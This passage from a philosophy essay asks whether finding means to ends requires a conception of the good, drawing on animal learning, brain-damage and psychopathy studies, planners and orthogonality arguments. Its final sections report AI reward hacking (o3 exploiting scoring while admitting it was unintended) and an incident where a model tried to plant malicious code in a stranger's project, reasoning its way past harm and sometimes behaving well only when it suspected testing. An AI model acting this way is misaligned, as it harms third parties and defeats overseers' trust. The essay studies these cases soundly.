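This fits the Theoretical Conception well, because the rats learned where the passages led before the last box contained anything they wanted. On day 11 they only had to learn that it contained food. But they weren't indifferent during the first ten days. They were hungry and may have been looking for food, and even the rats that never found any improved a little, so reaching the end may have been some sort of reward. The experiment shows that an animal can learn its way around before it has the particular end it later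 uses that knowledge for, but not that an animal with no ends would learn anything.

### When the food stops being worth having

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied how rats learn which outcomes are worth working for. The philosopher Susan Hurley describes experiments of this kind in *Making sense of animals*. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar, and the experimenters then teach it to associate sugar with nausea, a procedure called outcome devaluation. The rat immediately becomes less inclined to go where sugar usually arrives, but it doesn't press the lever less until it has encountered sugar again.

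Experimenters can also leave the sugar alone and change what the rat's behaviour achieves. The results are then the other way round:

| Behaviour | If it no longer brings food | If nausea has spoiled the food |
|---|---|---|
| Going to where food arrives | Continues, even if going there cancels the food | Declines at once |
| Pressing a lever | Declines | Continues until the rat meets the food again |

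After the nausea, the rat still knows that the lever produces sugar. Its reluctance to approach suggests that it has also learned, in some sense, that sugar is now unpleasant. But it doesn't connect the two until it tastes the sugar again. Dickinson and Balleine call this last step incentive learning, in which an animal finds out how much an outcome is worth to it by consuming it. So a rat has to learn how much to want the sugar separately from learning that the lever produces it, and it can be right about what the lever does while still wanting the sugar as much as it did before the nausea.

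One could object that the rat only ever wanted sugar it would enjoy, as Millie only wanted fresh milk, so pressing the lever stopped being a means to its end once sugar was spoiled for it. But then the rat was mistaken about what eating the sugar would be like, which is a factual mistake, just as a mistake about the lever would be.

If pressing a lever for sugar is taking a means to an end, rats are a problem for the conception claim. A rat that finds sugar disgusting presumably doesn't think that sugar, or anything else, is bad. O'Connell could answer that instrumental thought is a way of using concepts, and that what rats do only resembles it. That may be right, but it makes the claim about means less surprising. If a rat can adjust what it does to what it wants without any concept of the good, O'Connell is describing only what it takes to do this the way people do.

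### Reasons that work in one kind of situation

Hurley thinks animals can act for reasons of their own even if they lack full conceptual abilities, by which Hurley means the ability to take a thought apart and use the pieces in any context. Hurley requires that the animal be able to combine an end with different means, and a means with different ends, and that it be able to make mistakes.

A thermostat meets the first condition in a simple way, since it turns the heating on or off as needed. But if it keeps a room at 18 degrees, nothing about its workings settles whether it is failing to reach 20 or succeeding in reaching 18. O'Connell's question about what fixes success therefore arises here too. Hurley answers that animals are more complex than thermostats and have an evolutionary history, which gives their behaviour functions that it can fail to fulfil. If so, an animal can have a standard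 of success without a concept of the good.

Hurley admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but adds that having concepts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone sees that if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C, but never draws the same kind of conclusion about quantities of fruit. They might be following a general rule badly or a narrower rule well, and it is hard to say what makes it one or the other. Still, evolution's standards are probably rather coarse. They might settle that a rat eats to stay alive, but not whether Ruth's father should see harbours or his brother.

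An animal's ability to find means may also depend heavily on the situation. Sarah Boysen offered a chimpanzee called Sheba two dishes of sweets, one holding more than the other. Whichever dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimp, and Sheba got the remaining dish. She kept pointing to the larger amount, and so kept getting the smaller. Boysen had already taught her the numerals 1 to 4, and when numerals replaced the sweets, Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number. When the sweets returned, she pointed to the larger amount again.

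Hurley takes this as a possible "island" of practical rationality, in which the symbols let Sheba use a reason she couldn't use when she was looking at the sweets. Alternatively, Sheba may have known all along what she ought to do and been unable to stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. In a later experiment, Boysen and colleagues gave five chimps a choice between sweets and a numeral. Three did as well as they had with two numerals. Hurley argues that if the chimps' only trouble were resisting sweets, they should have found it harder when the alternative was a numeral than when it was a smaller pile of sweets. But one of the other two chimps mostly chose the sweets however many there were, and Hurley doesn't regard the matter as settled.

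On either interpretation, Sheba's desire for the sweets made it harder for her to get them. This is a problem for the view that creatures find means by attending to what is attractive about the end, though an appetite for sweets is not a conception of what is good about them.

Not everyone thinks reasons are the right thing to look for in animals. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that there are many possibilities between habit machines and full intentional agents, but doubts that the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and intentions is the right way to describe them.

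### A patient who did well in the laboratory

Like Sheba, who did better with symbols than with sweets, a patient known as EVR did better with problems in words than with similar problems in his life. Linquist and Bartol retell the history of EVR, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio later called Elliot, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*. He was an accountant with a family. When he was 35, surgeons removed his ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Afterwards he lost his job because he was late and disorganised, and lost his savings in a business partnership. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he also went through two divorces in two years.

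Elliot could spend hours deciding where to eat. He would discuss each restaurant's menu, seating plan and management, and drive round to see how busy they were. Even then he could not choose. Yet his intelligence and memory were normal or better. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio reported in 1991 that he also did well on laboratory tests of social reasoning, including one in which he had to find means to social ends.

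Elliot had not lost his evaluative concepts. In an earlier test, researchers told him about a castaway who killed his companion for food, was rescued, and had nightmares about it, but was refused treatment by a psychiatrist. Elliot said without hesitation that the psychiatrist was wrong, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge whether they deserve treatment. So Elliot isn't an example of someone who finds means without the concept of a worthwhile end. He seems to have lost the guidance that such concepts normally give, and his case shows that a person can lose much of it and still answer questions about means.

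But the tests made this easier. Paul Eslinger and Damasio, who first described Elliot in 1985, pointed out that a laboratory problem is stated in words, with everything relevant in one place. In life, a person first has to notice that there is a problem. If a tester asks how a newcomer to a town could make friends, the tester has already decided that making friends is what matters, and Elliot only has to say how. When he was choosing a restaurant, nobody had told him whether he needed a quick lunch or a quiet one.

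O'Connell could argue that Elliot knew more about the restaurants than most people would bother to find out, and perhaps couldn't choose because none of it told him what lunch was for. But any of the restaurants would have fed him, and there is no sign that he doubted it. He had found plenty of effective means to lunch and failed only to choose among them. An order slip reading "quiet, nearby, cheap" might have helped him choose as much as understanding why lunch is worth having.

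Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, on which bodily feelings mark options as good or bad and so guide decisions. Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of it. They think Elliot could list, weigh and rank his options, and that his trouble came either before this, in noticing that he had a decision to make, or afterwards, in acting on it. Eslinger and Damasio remarked that nothing seemed to propel Elliot into washing, eating or going to work when he woke up.

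Another experiment that Linquist and Bartol discuss also suggests that words made a difference. Researchers showed disturbing or erotic pictures to patients with the same kind of damage and measured changes in their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. The patients showed no response when they looked in silence, but responded normally when they described the pictures aloud.

Some other patients' results differ from Elliot's. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of people with brain damage, reports that ventromedial damage significantly reduces the ability to think of effective options in realistic situations, especially social ones. This may be because people with the damage lack information they need to find those options. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal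 Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 with damage to another frontal area and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group did worse than the volunteers at interpreting emotional expressions. Someone who can't tell that a friend is annoyed will be bad at finding ways to placate them, however much they value the friendship.

The closest human counterpart to the experiments with rats is *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017). Patients with these lesions learned which actions brought which foods, then ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it. They rated that food as healthy people would, but kept choosing the actions that produced it. This is good evidence that people can know what an action will bring and how much they like the result without combining the two when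 they choose. It is weaker evidence about means-end thought, because the study treats the patients' learning as a sign of intact habits, and a person can follow a habit without thinking about what it will get them.

### Psychopathy and imprudence

Elliot had lived by his values for 35 years before the operation, whereas people with psychopathy may have had few such values to begin with. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist of 20 traits, such as shallow feelings, lack of remorse, impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Each trait is scored from 0 to 2, and in North America a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy.

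People with psychopathy are notoriously selfish, but they also look after themselves badly. In *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits* (2013), Gary Watson, who devised the example of the squash player, explores the possibility that both failings arise because these people can't step back from their impulses and evaluate them. If so, they are always rather like the squash player, moved by what they want and unable to ask whether it is worth wanting. That would explain why they neglect their own future as well as other people.

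People with psychopathy sound a lot like merely instrumental reasoners. Wonderly observes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that they appear perfectly capable of basic means-end reasoning, and many manipulate others with great skill. But they do have some evaluative concepts. One item on the psychopathy checklist is a grandiose sense of self-worth, which would be hard to have without some idea of worth. A swindler may think it is good to be cleverer than everyone else, and that would be enough for the conception claim, even if the swindler is wrong.

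There is also some doubt about how good people with psychopathy are at means-end reasoning. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, review experiments in which they did worse than others at learning from rewards and punishments. In David Lykken's 1957 "mental maze", players chose between four levers 20 times in a row. Each time, one lever moved them on, and one of the three wrong ones gave them an electric shock. Players with psychopathy were worse at learning to avoid the shocks.

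Joseph Newman and colleagues used a card game in which players start with 10 chips worth money and may turn over up to 100 cards, stopping whenever they like. A picture card or an ace wins a chip, and any other card loses one. The chance of losing rises by ten percentage points with every ten cards, until the last ten all lose. A player who stops after 40 cards can expect to have about 30 chips, while one who goes through the whole pack ends up with none. Players with psychopathy tended to keep playing too long.

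The philosopher Heidi Maibom argued from results like these that people with psychopathy are instrumentally irrational, because they fail to will the necessary means to their ends. Jurjako and Malatesti reply that the players can't be blamed for not taking means they hadn't recognised. They compare the players to a colour-blind person whose task depends on telling red from green, and to Bernard Williams's example of someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin. Such people lack information, but they may reason well from the information they have.

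In support of this, they point out that the difficulty depends on how the task is set up. When the card game showed players their net earnings and made them pause before each choice, those with psychopathy did as well as everyone else. They also performed normally in a version of another task that involved only punishments.

If Jurjako and Malatesti are right, people with psychopathy have trouble finding means, which is where O'Connell would expect impaired valuing to show. Of the two leading explanations, James Blair's gives valuing a role. He holds that certain areas of the brain normally attach feelings to options, marking them as good or bad, and that these areas work poorly in psychopathy, so the person is slow to detect that a choice has started to lose money. Newman's rival explanation is that people with psychopathy have trouble shifting their attention from whatever they are focused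 on.

Blair's theory is probably the best scientific support for the idea that finding means depends on valuing. But it supports only a dependence on feelings that help people learn what leads to what, and a rat could have those. The players also didn't need a better understanding of why money is worth having. They all knew from the start that the chips were worth money, and a running total and a pause were enough for them to play as well as the others.

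The evidence is still disputed. Inti Brazil and colleagues found that people with psychopathy learned as well as others when they didn't know there was anything to learn, but did worse when the task called for deliberate learning. Brazil's group sometimes describes this as a failure to use available information, which would support Maibom's view. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that brain recordings suggest these people are less aware of their own errors, so the information may not be available to them in the relevant sense.

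Philosophers also disagree about how far the impairment in psychopathy extends. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* argues that we should expect anyone who can't grasp moral reasons to have wider defects in practical reasoning, and that research on psychopathy bears this out. In a later paper, Jurjako and Malatesti argue that the data don't show an incapacity that holds across contexts.

Jurjako and Malatesti suggest asking people what they are aware of while they play. Some patients with ventromedial damage have already provided this kind of evidence. In a task where the response that had been winning points began to lose them, some called out "they've switched!" and tried to tell themselves what to do, but kept making the losing response. They had evidently found the means but couldn't bring themselves to take it. If people with psychopathy said the same while continuing to turn over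 cards, Maibom would have a much better case, but it would be about taking means rather than finding them.

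## Artificial planners and language models

A computer program, unlike a rat or a patient with brain damage, wants nothing, but it can still find means to a goal. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, helped write the General Problem Solver. This program compared the current situation with the one its users had asked for, and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Simon and his colleagues called this means-ends analysis, and computer scientists later developed it into classical planning.

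### A three-step plan

A classical planner has four parts:

- A state is a list of the facts that hold at a given moment.
- An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards.
- The goal test checks whether a state includes the facts that make up the goal.
- The search tries out sequences of actions, without carrying them out, until one leads to a state that passes the goal test.

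Suppose the cupboard is closed, the bowl is in the cupboard and the egg is whole. The goal is for the egg to be in the bowl, and the planner has four possible actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cupboard | The cupboard is closed | The cupboard is open |
| Take out the bowl | The cupboard is open and the bowl is in it | The bowl is on the counter |
| Crack the egg into the bowl | The bowl is on the counter and the egg is whole | The egg is in the bowl, no longer whole |
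| Drop the egg | The egg is whole | The egg is on the floor, no longer whole |

The search then goes like this:

1. At the start, the only possible actions are opening the cupboard and dropping the egg. Neither passes the goal test.
2. After opening the cupboard, one can take out the bowl or drop the egg. After dropping the egg, one can only open the cupboard. Nothing passes yet.
3. With the bowl out and the egg still whole, one can crack the egg into the bowl. This passes.

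The plan is to open the cupboard, take out the bowl and crack the egg into it. The planner excludes dropping the egg because no sequence that includes it reaches the goal. Nothing in the table implies that wasting eggs is bad or that an egg in a bowl is worth having.

### Where the goal test comes from

O'Connell would point out that the planner has no information about what the egg is for. Suppose it is for a surprise breakfast and the cupboard door squeaks, so the three-step plan would wake the cook's partner. The programmer can add "the partner is asleep" to the starting facts and to the goal, and list waking the partner as an effect of opening a squeaky door. If the programmer also adds the action of oiling the hinge, the planner will find a quiet four-step plan that starts with oiling the hinge, even though it has no representation of why anyone would want quiet.

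But the programmer knew why, and had to use that knowledge in several places. Opening a cupboard also lets in light, stirs up dust and slightly wears the hinge. The programmer left these effects out because they don't matter to breakfast. So a human judgement about what matters shaped the planner's whole model of the kitchen, as well as its goal test.

The search works just as well on a goal that expresses nobody's judgement, though most goal tests do express someone's. Suppose someone sets the goal by drawing two facts about the kitchen from a hat: the bowl is on the counter, and the egg is on the floor. The planner will return a plan to open the cupboard, take out the bowl and drop the egg. Nobody thinks this is worth doing, but the plan would work, and a plan that left out opening the cupboard would not.

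I think this answers the determinacy argument for any end that someone or something has already made definite. Such an end has means whether or not anybody conceives of it as good. The planner doesn't show how a reasoner could write its own goal test for a good holiday, which was the harder problem for Ruth.

O'Connell could also deny that the planner has instrumental thoughts, on the grounds that it only manipulates symbols and "egg" refers to eggs because the programmer reads it that way. Since O'Connell's claims are about reasoners that use concepts, a program without concepts can't be a counterexample. That is fair, but here the planner lacks the concept of an egg. A robot that could recognise eggs and pick them up would be closer to having that concept without being any closer to having the concept of a worthwhile breakfast.

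### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom took it to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he described it as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. On this definition, the thesis implies that a reasoner can be extremely good at finding means to a silly or terrible end. O'Connell's goodness claim implies the opposite, because if counting sand isn't good, there are no correct means for the machine to find.

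The conception claim is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. A machine might be extremely good at counting sand and also believe that counting sand is the best thing it could do. So even if Bostrom is right, it doesn't follow that a merely instrumental reasoner is possible.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis that excludes goals referring to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals so complicated that checking them would severely impair the agent. In some designs, the utility function is separate from the part that works out how to maximise it, so engineers could replace the function without changing the rest. The kitchen planner has this design, and it used the same search for breakfast and for the slips from the hat. Armstrong adds that anyone who denies the thesis must think there is some goal that no efficient machine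 could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one.

Many designs have no separate utility function, and Armstrong has other arguments that cover them. One is that engineers might copy a human brain, and people's goals have ranged from those of saints to those of serial killers. This is good evidence that clever agents can want strange things. But the copy would have all the evaluative concepts of the original, so the argument provides no evidence about a reasoner that lacks them.

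Another argument starts from a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at whatever the gunman orders. Armstrong suggests building a machine with two parts that play these roles. One is a clever part whose only goal is to survive, and the other is a checker that punishes it whenever the assigned goal isn't being met. The checker needn't be intelligent, but it must be able to detect whether the goal is being met, which is easy if the goal is to make paperclips. A checker for fair settlements would need the concept of fairness or some stand-in for it. Armstrong claims only that the method works for goals that are easy to check.

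Armstrong also argues against the idea that all very intelligent machines would end up with the same morality, and repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The argument is about which ends a machine would adopt, and is relevant to finding means only because it suggests that a program can get much better at finding them without its ends changing.

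### Two kinds of intelligence

People who think AI could wipe out humanity often combine the orthogonality thesis with the claim that machines much more intelligent than us are a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that "intelligence" means something different in each claim. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape our control, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with general intelligence couldn't.

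Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. According to the people they criticise, the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent, but it couldn't think that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to draw the line there.

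Most of this line doesn't seem arbitrary to me. The first two thoughts are about what would lead to a win, and a planner with a detailed enough model of the world could reach them by working backwards from winning. But working backwards, however far, wouldn't lead it to the thought that some things matter more.

The bribe is a harder case. If the goal test only checks whether the opponent has resigned, paying the opponent to resign is an effective means. Most Go players would say that the program hadn't really won. Whether the bribe is a means to winning therefore depends on what counts as winning, even if nobody questions whether winning is worthwhile.

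Müller and Cannon also argue that a reasoner has to see what is relevant before it can see what would help, and that what is relevant changes. They compare a foot soldier, who carries out orders and tries to stay alive, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The kitchen planner is a very limited foot soldier, because it can't notice a squeaky hinge unless the programmer has listed hinges.

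The general doesn't obviously need evaluative concepts to do better, since losing the battle is just a means to winning the war. Müller and Cannon's other example is closer to what O'Connell needs. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. A program could aim at enjoyment too, but only if somebody had told it to or it could discover that this game wasn't about winning.

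### Doing mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality*, an essay published in The Gradient in February 2026, Peli Grietzer argues that rational agents do not have final goals. In Grietzer's account, rational people fit their actions into practices such as mathematics, friendship and kindness, much as a note fits into a melody. They promote each practice in its own way, so a mathematician advances mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, and a kind person spreads kindness by acting kindly.

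Scientists who cared only about getting people to believe the truth might use fraud, threats and bribery when these worked better than publishing. Grietzer thinks science depends on scientists mostly not doing this, because scientific practice is a better way to judge ideas than any one scientist's plan for its future.

For qualities such as kindness, Grietzer sketches a rule for choosing what to do. In simplified notation, the value of an action a is

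V(a) = f(k(a)) + g(K(a)),

where k(a) is how kind the action is and K(a) is how much kindness to expect from the agent's later actions if it does a. Both f and g have an upper limit, and the limit on g is lower. Say f can reach 10 and g can reach 3:

- A kind remark that changes little scores 9 + 1 = 10.
- A slightly brusque remark that will make the agent much kinder in future scores 8 + 3 = 11, so the agent prefers it.
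- A cruel act scores at most 1 + 3 = 4, however much kindness would follow.

An agent that follows this rule still reasons about means, because it has to predict what its actions will lead to. The rule mainly limits which means it will take. The difficult part is k, because somebody has to judge how kind it is to tell a grieving friend that it's time to clear out the wardrobe. A reasoner without evaluative concepts could apply the rule only if it got the ratings from someone else.

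Grietzer's argument is therefore mostly about how to choose and pursue what one values. It would also be about finding means if fraud could never advance science, but when a researcher bribes a journal to print a true result, the journal's readers still learn something true, just as Callard's cheating merchant still has the money. Grietzer also finds it hard to say where a practice stops. Proving a theorem is doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether a mathematician is doing mathematics while taking the bus to the office, or whether a machine would be while seizing the Earth's resources to power its calculations. On the Theoretical Conception, the bus is simply a means of getting to the office.

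### A badly worded wish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, came to the problem of determinate ends through engineering. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device that resets time repeatedly until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you ask the device to get her as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes, destroying the building and throwing your mother's body far away, which satisfies the request.

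You could also ask for her to be alive, but she might survive with terrible injuries. To say which injuries would be acceptable, you would have to say a lot about what makes her life worth living and what you would let happen to everyone else in the street. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

"Get my mother out" is like O'Connell's "make a pair of jeans" in that the words leave out most of what the speaker wants. But Yudkowsky thinks the device is dangerous because it is so good at producing the outcome it has been set to produce. That seems right, since distance from a building is definite. The example is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the device only discards futures in which your mother is too close to the building, without reasoning or ever considering an explosion.

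To find the right means to somebody else's end, it may be enough to know what that person values. A firefighter who had never met your mother and didn't much care about her would still bring her down the stairs of a burning building, because firefighters know that people who ask for help want their relatives alive. Language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of human writing, are the first machines to have much knowledge of what people value.

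### Models that cheat and can say so

An earlier program learned to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners* by trying to score points. It went in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that this program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant the game to be played. It found means to a high score by trial and error, but nobody could have expected it to understand the point of a race.

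On some programming tasks, language models that METR tested got high scores by exploiting the scoring system instead of solving the problem. After OpenAI's model o3 produced a plan of this kind, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its tricks were what the user wanted, so it didn't always recognise that they weren't.

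METR suggests that models learn to cheat because their training rewards high scores. The problem has persisted, and in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities.

O'Connell argued that a reasoner must know the point of a task to find the means of achieving it. In METR's clearest case, o3 could tell that the point was to solve the problem, but it found means to a different end. Evidently, a reasoner can know the point of a task without having that point as its own end.

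*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a more serious case from AISI's own testing. During a security exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise. No harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had treated this person as a simulated part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model from attacking. They took its summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it what it was doing. When asked, it usually answered, with about four additions, that the attack would be harmful and outside the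 limits of the task. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's device. The model had information that should have ruled out the attack and could draw the right conclusion when asked, but it often didn't consider the question while it was working. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about real harm. The models were like the hotel cook, who has firm views about what makes a life go well but never uses them when making omelettes.

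When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the person was real, it often reasoned badly. For instance, it inferred that the person was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Anthropic found similar "biased reasoning" in a separate incident and couldn't trace it to a single cause.

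Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and looked at the reasons the models gave when they didn't complete an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
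| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver an attack, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one, which Opus 5.5 never did. When GPT-5.5 went no further, the reason it gave was mostly that the attack wouldn't work, which a merely instrumental reasoner could also say. The comparison is only rough. Several of the newer models often suspected that researchers were testing their conduct, which may be why they behaved, and GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results it was seeing were fake.

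### Why language models are poor test cases

Language models use words like "harmful" and "cheating" correctly in cases they have never seen, whereas a merely instrumental reasoner has no evaluative concepts. They can still resemble such a reasoner, because they pursue a score or a task with great skill and what they say about right and wrong sometimes has no effect on what they do. Perhaps they only predict what people would call harmful, but even then they are drawing on a vast number of other people's value judgements.

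The successes of language models can also be explained in either way. Suppose Ruth asks a language model to plan a holiday for her father and mentions his new hip, and it suggests hotels with lifts. The model has found a suitable means without anyone specifying a lift. A defender of the Theoretical Conception could attribute this to factual knowledge about hips and stairs, while O'Connell could attribute it to what people have written about what makes a holiday miserable for an elderly parent. The model learned from both kinds of writing, and often the same sentence contained both.

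Removing words like "good" and "cruel" from a language model's training text wouldn't separate knowledge of effective means from ideas about what is worth pursuing. A recipe with no evaluative words still reflects somebody's view of which meals are worth cooking, and a hotel's website mentions the lift because guests care about it.

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is a much clearer case. It started with the rules, studied no human games, and became better than any human player. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so AlphaZero never had to work out what success was. To test a program on an end without such a definition, like a good holiday, engineers would have to teach it about transport, destinations and travellers' health without letting it learn what anyone thinks of them.
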